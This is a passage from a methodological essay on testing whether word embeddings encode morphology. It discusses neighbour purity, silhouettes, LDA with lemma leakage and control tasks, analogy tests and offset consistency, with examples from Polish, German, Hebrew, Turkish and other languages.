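$$\text{purity}_k(i)=\frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } i \text{ with the label of } i}{k}.$$

If a group has $m$ members among $n$ items, a random neighbour of a member belongs to the group with probability $(m-1)/(n-1)$. For four negation prefixes among 60 affixes, that is 3/59, or about 5%. If half of their twelve nearest neighbours (three for each prefix) were other members of the group, the purity would be 50%, about ten times the chance level. The score doesn't depend on a perplexity setting or a starting layout, but someone still has to choose $k$ and the group in advance.

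### Neighbours of German and Hebrew words

Cotterell and Schütze (2019) ran a test of this kind on German in *Morphological Word Embeddings*, which first appeared in 2015. German labels have several parts. *Stadt* ("city"), for instance, can be labelled as a noun, nominative, singular and feminine. Cotterell and Schütze gave each word its most frequent label. In each of ten rounds, they held out a different tenth of the words and predicted each held-out word's label by a vote among its nearest neighbours. They compared word2vec with a log-bilinear model, the type that Botha and Blunsom extended, and with a version of that model that also learned to predict grammatical labels. They trained all three on the same 200,000 words of newspaper text and gave the third model labels for the first half.

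| Vectors | Correct labels, all words | Correct labels, words whose label the third model never saw |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 10.2% | 14.8% |
| Log-bilinear | 22.1% | 15.3% |
| Log-bilinear with labels | 81.5% | 44.8% |

A corpus of 200,000 words is very small for word2vec. With 45 million words, a word's neighbours gave the right label more often, but still only about 22% of the time. The test is strict, since a noun with the right number and gender but the wrong case counts as an error. Cotterell and Schütze also give no majority baseline, so it is hard to judge how much better 10% or 22% is than guessing.

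The same paper includes a t-SNE plot with clear clusters by grammatical label, but the plotted model had learned from such labels, so the clusters partly reflect its training data. A reader who took the plot as typical of word embeddings would expect far more than the 22% that word2vec achieved. In the plot, the genitive adjective *sozialen* is close to the genitive noun *Friedens*, which Cotterell and Schütze attribute to the common phrase *sozialen Friedens* ("social peace").

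They also tried a more forgiving measure, which counts how many parts of the label differ between a word and its neighbours. By this measure, a word's 5 nearest neighbours were about as similar to it grammatically as its 50 nearest. Avraham and Goldberg (2017), in *The Interplay of Semantics and Morphology in Word Embeddings*, turned this measure into a score from 0 to 1 and applied it to Hebrew. A neighbour that matches four of the five parts of a word's label scores 0.8, and they averaged these scores over the ten nearest neighbours of 100 random words. They built word vectors by adding up different components, and also tested how well each model agreed with human judgements of similarity in meaning.

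| Ingredients of each vector | Grammatical agreement | Similarity of meaning | Similarity of meaning, rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 0.626 | 0.707 | 0.675 |
| Its lemma only | 0.491 | 0.713 | 0.816 |
| The word and its grammatical label | 0.907 | 0.687 | 0.528 |

The lemma-only model gives all the forms of a word the same vector, so it can't distinguish "she looked" from "we will look". Its neighbours still match on about half of the grammatical parts (0.491), because a lemma fixes the part of speech and some values are common everywhere. That makes 0.491 a more sensible baseline than 0 for plain word vectors, which score 0.626, a modest improvement.

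The table also shows that adding the grammatical label brings grammatical relatives closer, but they displace words with related meanings, and this loss is large for rare words. Because a word has a limited number of nearest neighbours, low purity can mean that similarity in meaning outweighs similarity in grammar, as it does for "cats" and "cat" in the toy example.

### Uspanteko and Tsez

Botha and Blunsom plotted affixes, and Ginn and Palmer (2024) came closer to this than studies of whole words do. In *Decomposing Fusional Morphemes with Vector Embeddings*, they trained vectors on sequences of glosses, the labels linguists write for each morpheme in a sentence, and treated each gloss as a word. Their data were 9,774 glossed sentences of Uspanteko, a Mayan language of Guatemala with about 6,000 speakers, and 7,116 of Tsez, a language of Daghestan with about 14,000. They used both versions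 of word2vec and an older method that counts which glosses occur together and compresses the table of counts.

Each of these vectors represents a category that linguists had already identified. Two negative prefixes with the same gloss would share one vector, so the method cannot measure how close un- is to dis-. It does show whether related categories occur in similar contexts. In the word2vec results for Uspanteko, the nearest neighbour of "transitive verb stem" was "intransitive verb stem", and that of the first-person singular subject marker was the second-person singular one. These two person markers probably have similar vectors because they fill the same slot before a verb.

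The counting method gave much less sensible neighbours. Of the 60 Uspanteko glosses that Ginn and Palmer list, 20 had the same nearest neighbour, the marker for a second-person plural object. A vector that is the nearest neighbour of a third of the glosses shows nothing about their grammar, so it makes sense to check how often each item appears as a neighbour before interpreting any pair.

Ginn and Palmer then tested the whole arrangement at once. They represented each person marker as a vector of ones and zeros recording its features, such as "first person" and "plural", and calculated the cosine between these hand-made vectors for every pair of markers with a feature in common. If the learned vectors reflect the features, their cosines should rise and fall with those of the hand-made vectors. They repeated this test for 460 combinations of vector length and context window per method, and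 compared the results with those for randomly chosen vectors.

| | Counting method | word2vec (bag of words) | word2vec (skip-gram) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uspanteko, average correlation | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Uspanteko, random vectors | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Tsez, average correlation | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Tsez, random vectors | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The correlations are low but consistently above the random ones. Ginn and Palmer report a significant difference for every method and language. But the 460 runs all use the same sentences, so their agreement is little evidence of what another collection of texts would give.

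They were wise to report averages. The best single setting for Uspanteko had a correlation of 0.68, but the best result with random vectors was 0.49. Uspanteko has only about a dozen person markers, which make at most a few dozen pairs, so with 460 attempts some random set will fit them fairly well. The counting method, which had the worst neighbours, also had the highest correlations for Tsez. A method can therefore get the broad arrangement roughly right and still get individual neighbours wrong.

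The size of the context window also matters. For the counting method, the correlation was highest when the window covered only one or two glosses on each side. Immediate neighbours depend more on grammar, and distant ones more on topic. *The Paradigm Discovery Problem* (2020) sorts word forms into grammatical categories by clustering fastText vectors, and it uses a window of one word for this reason. Cotterell and Schütze give a similar explanation for word2vec's poor results in German. A low purity score may simply be the result of training the vectors with a wide window.

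### Silhouettes and shuffled labels

The silhouette score measures how much closer a group's members are to one another than to everything else, which purity ignores. Computing it in the full space prevents the projection from inflating it. The scores are usually small, though. If all vectors have length 1, the cosine within a group is 0.3 and the cosine with the nearest other group is 0.1, then the distances are $\sqrt{2-0.6}\approx1.18$ and $\sqrt{2-0.2}\approx1.34$. The silhouette is only about 0.12, although the group is quite distinct by the standards of word vectors.

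A score of 0.12 can only be interpreted against a baseline. *Examining the Limits of Word2Vec with Toki Pona* (2026) provides a baseline for its vectors of Toki Pona, a constructed language with a very small vocabulary. The study used an algorithm to group the words at many different thresholds and kept the grouping with the highest silhouette, which was 0.261 for one body of text and 0.267 for another. Because the algorithm finds groups in any data, the study also ran it 30 times on random vectors.

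When the labels come from a grammar book, shuffling them is a better baseline because it leaves the vectors unchanged. A program calculates the average silhouette of the words with each affix, shuffles the labels among the words a thousand times, and counts how often the shuffled labels score at least as high as the real ones. With several groups, a shuffled score tends to fall slightly below zero, since the silhouette compares a word's own group with the nearest other group.

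If the data contain several forms of the same word, the program must shuffle labels between whole lemmas rather than between individual words. "Unlock", "unlocks" and "unlocked" are close together because they are forms of one verb. The real labels keep them in one group, while a word-by-word shuffle scatters them over several, so the real labels would score better than the shuffled ones even if un- contributed nothing to the vectors. The same problem is more serious with classifiers.

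### Classifier tests

For classifier tests, in which a program learns labels from some words and predicts them for others, one common choice is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It treats the words of each class as a cloud of points and assumes that all the clouds have the same shape. For a vector $x$, it calculates a score for every class $c$ and picks the highest:

$$\delta_c(x)=x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c-\tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c .$$

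Here $\mu_c$ is the average vector of the class, $\pi_c$ is its share of the training words, and $\Sigma$ describes how widely words of the same class spread in each direction. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives little weight to directions in which words of the same class differ a lot.

This is why LDA can find grammatical structure that t-SNE doesn't show. In the toy example, "cats", "dogs" and "houses" are 10 units apart in topic and identical in number. LDA therefore relies almost entirely on the number direction, even though a plural is only one unit away from its singular. t-SNE starts from plain distances, in which 10 units of topic outweigh one unit of number.

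The score should be compared with a majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. It can also help to calculate the share of the baseline's errors that the classifier removes. A classifier with 93% accuracy against a baseline of 84% removes 9 of 16 percentage points of error, or 56%. One with 85% accuracy against a baseline of 59% removes 63%, which is arguably the better result.

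### A test on Polish

Orzechowska and Baayen (2026), in *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics*, compare t-SNE plots with LDA for a wide range of properties. They started from 456 dictionary words that begin with a consonant cluster created by one of the prefixes s-, z-, w- and wz-, and collected the inflected forms of these words from a corpus of 300 million words. Many Polish forms have more than one reading (*stali* can be a form of the noun "steel", the adjective "stable" or the verb "stand"), so they kept only the most frequent reading of each. They found fastText vectors for 7,997 forms of 418 lemmas, with an average of 19 forms per lemma and a maximum of 42, for the verb *wprowadzać* ("to introduce"). A second set of vectors, made with word2vec, covers 5,936 forms of 412 lemmas. Both sets have 300 dimensions.

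They tested LDA by leaving out one word at a time, training on all the others and predicting the label of the missing word.

| Property | t-SNE plot (fastText) | LDA, fastText (baseline) | LDA, word2vec (baseline) | Differs between forms of one lemma? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | past apart from the rest | 99% (49%) | 90% (65%) | yes |
| Person | clear groups | 99% (60%) | 93% (84%) | yes |
| Number | mostly clear | 96% (65%) | 90% (68%) | yes |
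| Case | mostly clear | 89% (28%) | 83% (29%) | yes |
| Aspect | scattered | 97% (60%) | 85% (59%) | rarely |
| Prefix type | scattered | 97% (40%) | 90% (41%) | hardly ever |
| Ease of separating the prefix | scattered | 82% (56%) | 70% (54%) | hardly ever |
| Sound pattern of the cluster | scattered | 82% (30%) | 61% (29%) | hardly ever |
| Number of consonants in the cluster | scattered | 81% (57%) | 71% (55%) | hardly ever |

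The last column follows from Polish grammar and from the way the study lists its words. Aspect distinguishes an ongoing action (imperfective, *pisać*, "to be writing") from a completed one (perfective, *napisać*, "to write down"). "Prefix type" means the sound of the prefix, which has seven variants, such as /s/, /z/, /f/ and /v/. The sound pattern of a cluster is whether its consonants become louder or softer towards the vowel.

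fastText does better throughout, by 10.5 points on average, since it has access to the letters of each word. But word2vec also beats every baseline, which Orzechowska and Baayen take as evidence that the contexts of words carry information about grammar and even about sound. In a separate analysis, the shift vectors from singular to plural nouns also grouped by case.

With fastText, LDA recognised only 64% of the accusative forms and mistook most of the others for nominatives. The two cases often have the same form in Polish, and a single vector has to represent both uses, so the label for such words is partly arbitrary and no classifier could do much better on them.

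As with the German particle verbs, the plot for aspect hides information that the vectors contain. LDA misclassified only 217 of the 6,842 forms.

The plot separates the past from the other tenses but mixes the present and the future. In Polish, a perfective verb has no present tense, and its non-past forms refer to the future (*robię* means "I am doing" and *zrobię* "I will do"). Imperfective verbs form their future with a separate auxiliary. Among the single words in this study, the distinction between present and future that the plot misses is therefore the same as the distinction between imperfective and perfective verbs. With fastText, LDA confused the two tenses in only 7 of the 1,259 present and future forms.

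### Does variance explain what the plots leave out?

Orzechowska and Baayen suggest that t-SNE shows a property only if it accounts for a substantial part of the vectors' variance (their overall spread). To test this, they used PCA to convert the 300 dimensions into components ordered by variance. The first 50 components accounted for 55% of the variance and the first 100 for 73%. They then ran LDA on only the first few components, and its accuracy rose as they added more.

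Tense needed only about 10 components, and person, number and case did well with 50. The number of consonants and the ease of separating the prefix needed at least 200, and the sound pattern 250. The properties that needed the most components are also scattered in the plots, which broadly fits the explanation.

Aspect is an exception. Fifty components gave good results for it, and with 100 it came very close to its best score, as gender did. By this measure, aspect is among the properties tied to substantial variance, and Orzechowska and Baayen list it with tense and person in their discussion. Yet they attribute its scattered plot to information being spread over many dimensions, so at least one of these statements must be incomplete.

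Part of the difficulty is that the test does not measure how much variance a property explains. LDA can find a faint direction inside the first 50 components as easily as a strong one. A more direct measure is the share of the total variance that comes from the difference between the class averages. For two classes with shares $\pi$ and $1-\pi$ and average vectors $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, it is

$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}{\text{total variance}} .$$

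A low value for aspect and higher values for tense and person would support the explanation.

Another possible reason for the scatter is that t-SNE arranges words by several properties at once. The Polish plots consist of many small islands, each with its own part of speech, case, number or gender. Gerunds and passive participles exist in both aspects, so an island of instrumental gerunds would contain perfective and imperfective forms. Such a map looks mixed throughout when coloured by aspect, even if the two aspects occupy different halves of every island. The exceptions reported in the study are consistent with this explanation. Imperfective forms dominate the centre of the map, which contains the present-tense verbs and active participles, and these exist only in the imperfective. The clearest group of perfective forms is the future verbs.

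Neighbour purity could distinguish between these explanations. For each word, a program would find the nearest neighbours with the same part of speech, case and number, and count how many have the same aspect. High purity would mean that aspect is a local pattern within the islands, while purity near the baseline would mean that it is a small difference that only a classifier picks up.

### Other forms of the same word

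The high scores for the last four properties in the table have a more serious problem. Leaving out one form at a time keeps the other forms of its lemma in the training data. When LDA predicts the prefix type of one form of *wprowadzać*, the training data include 41 others, all labelled /f/ because every form of the verb begins with the same sounds. If the vectors of these forms are alike, LDA can predict the label from that similarity, without any general link between vectors and prefixes. This argument is based on how the method works, and nobody appears to have tested it on these data.

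Leaving out one word at a time does protect against memorising individual words, which was its purpose. There are 7,997 forms and only 300 dimensions, so a flat boundary could not separate random labels for single forms. But the last four properties belong to lemmas, and there are only 418 of those. Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem on linear separability gives the share of all possible two-way labellings of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions that a flat boundary can separate, provided that the points are not in some special alignment:

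$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

If each of the 418 lemmas were given one of two "grammatical" labels by a coin toss, a flat boundary in 300 dimensions could almost certainly separate the lemmas' average vectors by label. The probability that such a boundary exists equals the probability of getting at most 300 heads in 417 coin tosses. The expected number of heads is about 208, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the probability of more than 300 is below one in a billion billion.

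LDA doesn't look for a perfect boundary, so its score on such labels would be lower. For two equally common labels, it draws the same boundary as a least-squares regression on the values +1 and −1. Suppose for simplicity that all the forms of a lemma had the same vector. The regression would then fit 301 adjustable numbers to 418 distinct points. On average, the fitted value for a lemma is its own label times $h=301/418\approx0.72$, plus a random contribution from the other lemmas with variance $h(1-h)$. The sign is right with probability

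$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{h}{1-h}}\right)\approx 95\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Leaving out one of a lemma's 19 forms would hardly change this. In reality, the forms of a lemma differ from one another, which should lower the figure by an unknown amount. It still shows that 81% against a baseline of 57%, the result for the number of consonants, is not convincing evidence by itself.

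By the same formula, LDA's accuracy on meaningless labels rises from about 65% with 50 components to 71% with 100 and 83% with 200. Orzechowska and Baayen interpret the slow rise in accuracy for the cluster properties as a sign that information is spread thinly over the whole space, but LDA would produce a similar curve by memorising lemmas.

The word2vec results for prefix type also suggest that LDA recognises particular verbs. The prefixes s- and z- have the same basic meaning according to the paper, and the choice between /s/ and /z/ depends on whether the next consonant is voiced. word2vec has no access to letters or sounds, yet LDA confused /s/ and /z/ in only 31 cases and classified 4,347 forms with these prefixes correctly. The prefixes' meaning can't explain this because they share it, but recognising the verb would be enough to tell them apart.

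Recognising lemmas probably doesn't explain the whole result, however. The number of consonants is about as constant within a lemma as the prefix type, so lemma recognition alone would probably give similar scores for both. With word2vec, the scores were 71% for the number of consonants and 90% for prefix type. Some of the prefix result may come from a real link with meaning, such as w- for movement into something.

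The objection doesn't apply to tense, person, number and case in the same way. A verb has forms in several tenses and persons, so recognising the verb does not reveal the tense or person of a given form. The objection applies partly to aspect. The study follows the dictionaries in giving perfective and imperfective partners separate entries, so most verb lemmas probably have a single aspect, and the 97% may partly reflect this.

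### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring memorisation by training the same classifier again on a control task, in which each word is given a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. The classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A high score on the real task means little if the classifier does almost as well on the control task.

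They tried this with ELMo, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, and a set of 45 parts of speech. A linear classifier and a small neural network were almost equally accurate on the real task, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear classifier scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%, so their selectivity was 26.0 and 4.5 points. Reducing the network's hidden units from the usual 1,000 to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such networks, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

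Hewitt and Liang found that the network often labelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear classifier made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the network combined two separate clues, one that the word was plural and one that it was a name, into a conclusion that the vectors did not support.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The first layer of ELMo scored higher than the second on parts of speech (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective by 5.4 points. An untrained version of the network reached 96.3%, mostly because its vectors made individual words easy to recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internal workings of AI models, still presents control tasks as the way to check a high score.

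Hewitt and Liang's control task has to be changed for the Polish data. Their words occur many times, in both training and test sentences, so a classifier can memorise the words' random labels. Each Polish form occurs only once, as a single vector, so a random label for a form in the test set would be impossible to predict. LDA would score no better than the baseline on the random labels, and its selectivity would look excellent. The random labels therefore have to be assigned by lemma, so that all forms of a lemma share one label.

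*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models that reason step by step, uses two controls that would also work well for word embeddings. Its classifiers might have relied on a state's position in the chain of reasoning, so one control gives all the states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. For word embeddings, lemmas would take the place of positions. A researcher could give each of the 418 lemmas a random prefix type, in the real proportions, and test how well LDA predicts it. For tense, the researcher could shuffle the labels among the forms of each verb, which should make the score drop sharply.

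Researchers do not fully agree on what a control task shows. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its method scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, this would make it the least selective method in the comparison, which contradicted the study's other evidence. The study attributes the contradiction to the assumption that vectors cannot contain information about random labels. In a sense they can, because a vector that identifies a word also identifies any label assigned to that word. This matters less for the Polish prefixes, since the aim there is to find out how much LDA can achieve by recognising lemmas.

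### Holding out whole lemmas

The more direct remedy is to keep every form of a lemma on the same side of the split. A researcher divides the 418 lemmas into ten groups, trains LDA on nine of them, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been tested. LDA is then always tested on lemmas it was not trained on. *Morphological Inflection* (2023) argues for similar care when testing programs that produce inflected forms. Random splits in that task favour easy test items whose lemma also appears in the training data, and the paper recommends separate scores for seen and unseen lemmas.

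Orzechowska and Baayen do not report a control task or a test on unseen lemmas for their classifier. They did hold out 400 words for a separate model in the study, which predicts meaning from form and form from meaning, but they chose words whose stems occurred in the training data.

If lemmas were held out, related ones would need to stay on the same side of the split. For example, *wschodzić* ("to rise"), *wschód* ("sunrise") and *wschodni* ("eastern") share a prefix and stem. The rarer prefix types would also have few lemmas. The variant /fs/ has 242 forms in the study, or about 13 lemmas at the average of 19 forms per lemma, so its score would be uncertain.

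In a test on unseen lemmas, the scores for tense, person and number should barely change. A sharp fall would mean that the reasoning above is wrong somewhere. The scores for the cluster properties could drop to their baselines, which would mean that LDA had been memorising lemmas. Prefix type with word2vec vectors is the most interesting case, because an accuracy well above 41% would be good evidence that Polish prefixes are reflected in the contexts where words appear. The same result with fastText would be harder to interpret, since fastText can recognise the prefix from its spelling.

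Classifiers are less useful for a plot like Botha and Blunsom's. With only 60 affixes in 100 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate them however they are labelled. Testing the classifier on one left-out affix at a time would still be fair, but with four negation prefixes, a single mistake changes that group's success rate by 25 percentage points. Neighbour purity in the full space, with the groups fixed in advance and shuffled labels for comparison, suits such small sets better.

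## Difference vectors and analogies

Classifiers and neighbour counts deal with words one at a time. The claim behind analogies such as "biggest" minus "big" plus "small" concerns pairs of words: a grammatical rule should have the same shift vector for every word, so that

$$\text{cats}-\text{cat}\approx\text{dogs}-\text{dog}.$$

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig turned this claim into a test in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). Each question gives a complete pair, $a$ and $a^*$, such as "cat" and "cats", and the base $b$ of a second pair, such as "dog". The program adds the first pair's shift vector to $b$ and answers with the nearest word:

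$$\underset{x\notin\{a,\,a^*,\,b\}}{\arg\max}\;\cos\bigl(x,\;b+a^*-a\bigr).$$

The questions covered forms of adjectives, nouns and verbs, and with the best vectors the program answered almost 40% correctly. Random guesses would almost never be right, because the program chooses from tens of thousands of words. Mikolov and colleagues then published a larger set with 10,675 grammatical questions and 8,869 on other relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. This set, known as the Google analogy test, became a standard way to compare word embeddings.

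### Correct answers without a constant step

The condition $x\notin\{a,a^*,b\}$ has a large effect on the answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed it and tested word2vec vectors on the questions of the Google test. The nearest word was then $b$ in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in another 5%, so the program would nearly always have answered "dog" or "cats". Linzen concedes that a person would rule out the question words too, but people add this rule to the program, so it is not evidence about the geometry of the vectors.

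Linzen also tested simpler formulas. One ignores the shift vector and returns the word nearest to $b$. For plurals it was right 70% of the time, because a singular noun's nearest neighbour is often its plural. Subtracting the shift vector from $b$ instead of adding it, which should lead away from the plural, was still right 45% of the time. But the simpler formulas did poorly on superlatives such as "worst", so the full formula's success there is better evidence of a constant step.

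| Context window in training | Full formula | Word nearest to $b$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words on each side | 53% | 11% | 42 points |
| 5 words on each side | 60% | 24% | 36 points |
| 10 words on each side | 58% | 25% | 33 points |

The vectors with the lowest analogy score have the widest margin, so someone choosing vectors by analogy score would have rejected the ones with the most evidence for constant steps.

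Another check is to reverse the questions. The step from "screaming" to "scream" is the step from "scream" to "screaming" with the opposite sign, so a test of constant steps should give the same score in both directions. Linzen found that accuracy fell by 11 points on average after reversal. The categories that changed most were mostly those where the nearest-word formula also changed most (a correlation of 0.72).

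Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explain these results with a little algebra. Let $o_a=a^*-a$ and $o_b=b^*-b$ be the two shift vectors, where $b^*$ is the right answer, and suppose that all word vectors have length 1. Apart from a factor that is the same for every candidate, the score of the right answer is

$$(b+o_a)\cdot b^* = b\cdot b^* \;+\; o_a\cdot o_b \;+\; o_a\cdot b .$$

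The first term measures how close "dog" is to "dogs". Only the second measures whether the two steps agree, and the third doesn't depend on the answer. Fournier and colleagues calculated the terms for vectors that Mikolov and colleagues trained on Google News, and the first was much larger than the others.

The question word $b$ has a score of $1+o_a\cdot b$, so the right answer beats it only if $o_a\cdot o_b>1-b\cdot b^*$. The squared length of $o_b$ is $2(1-b\cdot b^*)$. If the two shift vectors are equally long, the condition therefore comes down to

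$$\cos(o_a,o_b)>\tfrac12 .$$

In the same word vectors, two difference vectors for the same inflectional rule have an average cosine of only 0.295, which explains why the vector predicted for an analogy is usually closest to the question word itself.

Suppose that "dog" has a cosine of 0.7 with "dogs" and 0.6 with the next nearest word, "puppy", which is unrelated to the shift from "cat" to "cats". Suppose also that the shifts of "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.3. If $o_a\cdot b$ is zero, "dog" scores 1, "dogs" scores $0.7+0.3\times0.6=0.88$ and "puppy" scores 0.6. The 0.6 in the sum is the product of the two shifts' lengths. With "dog" excluded, the program correctly chooses "dogs". It would also do so if the two shifts had nothing in common, because "dogs" would still score 0.7 and "puppy" 0.6.

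### Inflection and derivation

The Google test contains few derivational rules, so Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. It covers 40 relations, ten of them inflectional and ten derivational, with 50 word pairs each. They left out morphological pairs like "walk" and "walks", which can be either nouns or verbs, and used the most frequent pairs that remained.

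One set of GloVe vectors, learned from counts of how often words occur together, scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS. A model that compresses a table of such counts scored 22.1% on BATS. With a three-word window, its scores varied widely between relations.

| Relation | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Regular plural | student, students | 71% |
| Verb with -ing | follow, following | 71% |
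| Superlative | strong, strongest | 57% |
| Prefix re- | create, recreate | 24% |
| Suffix -ly | usual, usually | 18% |
| Prefix un- | able, unable | 13% |
| Suffix -ness | same, sameness | 13% |
| Suffix -able | allow, allowable | 4% |
| Suffix -less | life, lifeless | 0% |

The ten inflectional relations average about 45% and the ten derivational ones about 10%. Gladkova and colleagues expected inflection to be easier than semantic relations, but were surprised by how hard derivation was.

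The low scores, such as 13% for un-, do not prove that derivational shifts are irregular. In the formula of Fournier and colleagues, the first term contributes little for a word that is far from its base, however regular the shift. "Lifeless" is probably much further from "life" than "students" is from "student", since adding -less changes the meaning and the part of speech. Mistakes can also come from words that happen to be nearby. When the compressed-count models had to complete "cherry is to red as potato is to ...", they typically gave a form of a word already in the question, such as "potatoes".

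### Measuring whether shifts are parallel

Fournier and colleagues answered this question by comparing the shift vectors with one another and leaving the nearest words out of it. They scale each shift vector in a relation to length 1 and take the average cosine over all pairs of shifts, which they call the offset concentration score ("offset" is another name for a shift vector):

$$\text{OCS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i} o_i\cdot o_j .$$

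The score can be positive even when the words are paired incorrectly. If the singulars occupy one region of the space and the plurals another, every shift from the first region to the second points roughly the same way, even one from "cat" to "dogs". Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the second words of the pairs and recalculated the shifts. Their pairing consistency score is the chance that a randomly chosen cosine between two real shifts is larger than one between two shuffled shifts. It is 0.5 if the correct pairing makes no difference and 1 if every real cosine exceeds every shuffled one.

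| word2vec vectors, BATS relations | Inflection | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct analogies, question words excluded | 68.6% | 15.8% |
| Correct analogies, nothing excluded | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Average cosine between real shifts | 0.295 | 0.156 |
| Average cosine between shuffled shifts | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Pairing consistency (chance is 0.5) | 0.851 | 0.679 |

Shuffling leaves more than a third of the agreement between inflectional shifts and more than half of the agreement between derivational ones. Even so, consistency is well above chance for both. Derivation now looks intermediate rather than hopeless. Its shifts are more consistent than those for encyclopedic relations such as countries and capitals (0.559), although word2vec solves slightly more encyclopedic analogies (19.8%) than derivational ones.

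The two tests can also rank models differently. ConceptNet Numberbatch's vectors combine text with a network of general knowledge. It scored only 36% on the inflectional analogies, about half of word2vec's score, but its pairing consistency for inflection was 0.924, the highest of the six models.

A consistent direction is not the same as a constant step. Fournier and colleagues show that the average cosine between $N$ shifts and their common direction is

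$$\sqrt{\frac1N+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\text{OCS}} .$$

With 50 pairs, this gives about 0.56 for inflection and 0.42 for derivation, compared with 0.14 for shifts in random directions. So even for inflection, most of a typical shift vector is not along the common direction.

*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) accepts that word vectors encode regular directions as well as similarity, and calls for more research into how these directions arise. It rejects one proposed explanation, which treats a word as a paraphrase of several others (for example, "king" as "man" plus "royal"). It also argues that explaining success on the analogy test would not be satisfying, because the test is not a useful measure.

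The same approach would suit the negation group in Botha and Blunsom's plot, because an affix vector in their model is roughly an average of shifts. In word2vec, which doesn't share parts between words, a researcher could collect the shifts for un-, in-, mis- and dis- and average the cosines between shifts with different prefixes. If negation has its own direction, this average should be higher than the average cosine between these shifts and those for prefixes such as re- and over-. It should also fall when the researcher shuffles the prefixed words among their bases. In- is the hardest of the four to test because words such as "invaluable" don't simply negate their bases, so the pairs would have to come from a dictionary.

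### Discovering affixes from shift vectors

If shifts are even moderately consistent, a program should be able to use them to discover morphological rules. Soricut and Och (2015) describe such a method in *Unsupervised Morphology Induction Using Word Embeddings*. According to a reader's notes on the paper, *Soricut and Och 2015* (2016), the program first extracts candidate rules for prefixes and suffixes from a vocabulary, then trains word vectors and uses regularities in them to learn which transformations are real. Spelling alone would suggest that -ly turns "quick" into "quickly" and "ear" into "early". But adding the shift from "quick" to "quickly" to the vector for "slow" should give a point near "slowly", whereas adding the shift from "ear" to "early" should not.

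Soricut and Och tested the method on six languages and nine datasets and reported significant improvements in every language. This is good evidence that the shifts are regular enough to be useful. The test is easier than an analogy question, though, because the spelling has already narrowed the possibilities and the vectors only need to separate good candidates from bad ones.

Musil, Vidra and Mareček (2019), in *Derivational Morphological Relations in Word Embeddings*, looked for kinds of meaning instead of spelling rules. They took word pairs from DeriNet, a network that arranges almost a million Czech dictionary words into derivation trees, calculated a shift vector for each pair, and clustered the vectors without labels. The clusters largely matched semantic categories that people had assigned by hand. Ideally, for example, the shifts from "bake" to "baker" and from "govern" to "governor"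 should be in the same cluster, since both add the meaning of a person who does something.

In the master's thesis *Distributional Investigation of Some Frequent Turkish Derivational Affixes for Exploring Their Semantics*, Özdemir (2021) applied the same idea to Turkish, using fastText vectors for 8,503 pairs with ten kinds of suffix. Özdemir tried three clustering methods, each with ten clusters. Gaussian mixture models, which describe the data as overlapping clouds of points, gave the clearest results when the word vectors were scaled first.

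| Suffix | Example | Share of all pairs | Highest share in a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| -lık ("-ness", "-ship") | *hoşnut*, *hoşnutluk* | 36% | 99% |
| -lı ("with") | *manzara*, *manzaralı* | 19% | 94% |
| -cı (person or agent) | *bağış*, *bağışçı* | 17% | 89% |
| -ış (noun from a verb) | *aktar*, *aktarış* | 7% | 73% |
| -sız ("without") | *sorun*, *sorunsuz* | 11% | 34% |

The suffix -sız ("without") never had its own cluster and mostly shared clusters with its opposite, -lı ("with"). This is expected if the vectors reflect context, because people write about things with and without a property in similar ways. The two suffixes share no consonants, so their spelling is unlikely to explain the shared clusters.

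The thesis's cluster tables also don't match its data. The suffix -laş ("become") accounts for 575 pairs, or 6.8% of the data. If the clusters contained all of these pairs, -laş would make up at least 6.8% of some cluster, but its share never exceeds 2% in any table. Most of the pairs must therefore be missing from the tables, and the thesis does not explain why. The results for the more common suffixes don't depend on these pairs, but those suffixes' shares of the clusters might be lower with the full data.

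### Letter strings that survive subtraction

Özdemir's clusters may also reflect the spelling of the endings, a possibility that doesn't arise with word2vec. A fastText vector is a sum over a word's letter strings, so subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels the strings they share and leaves the ones around the ending.

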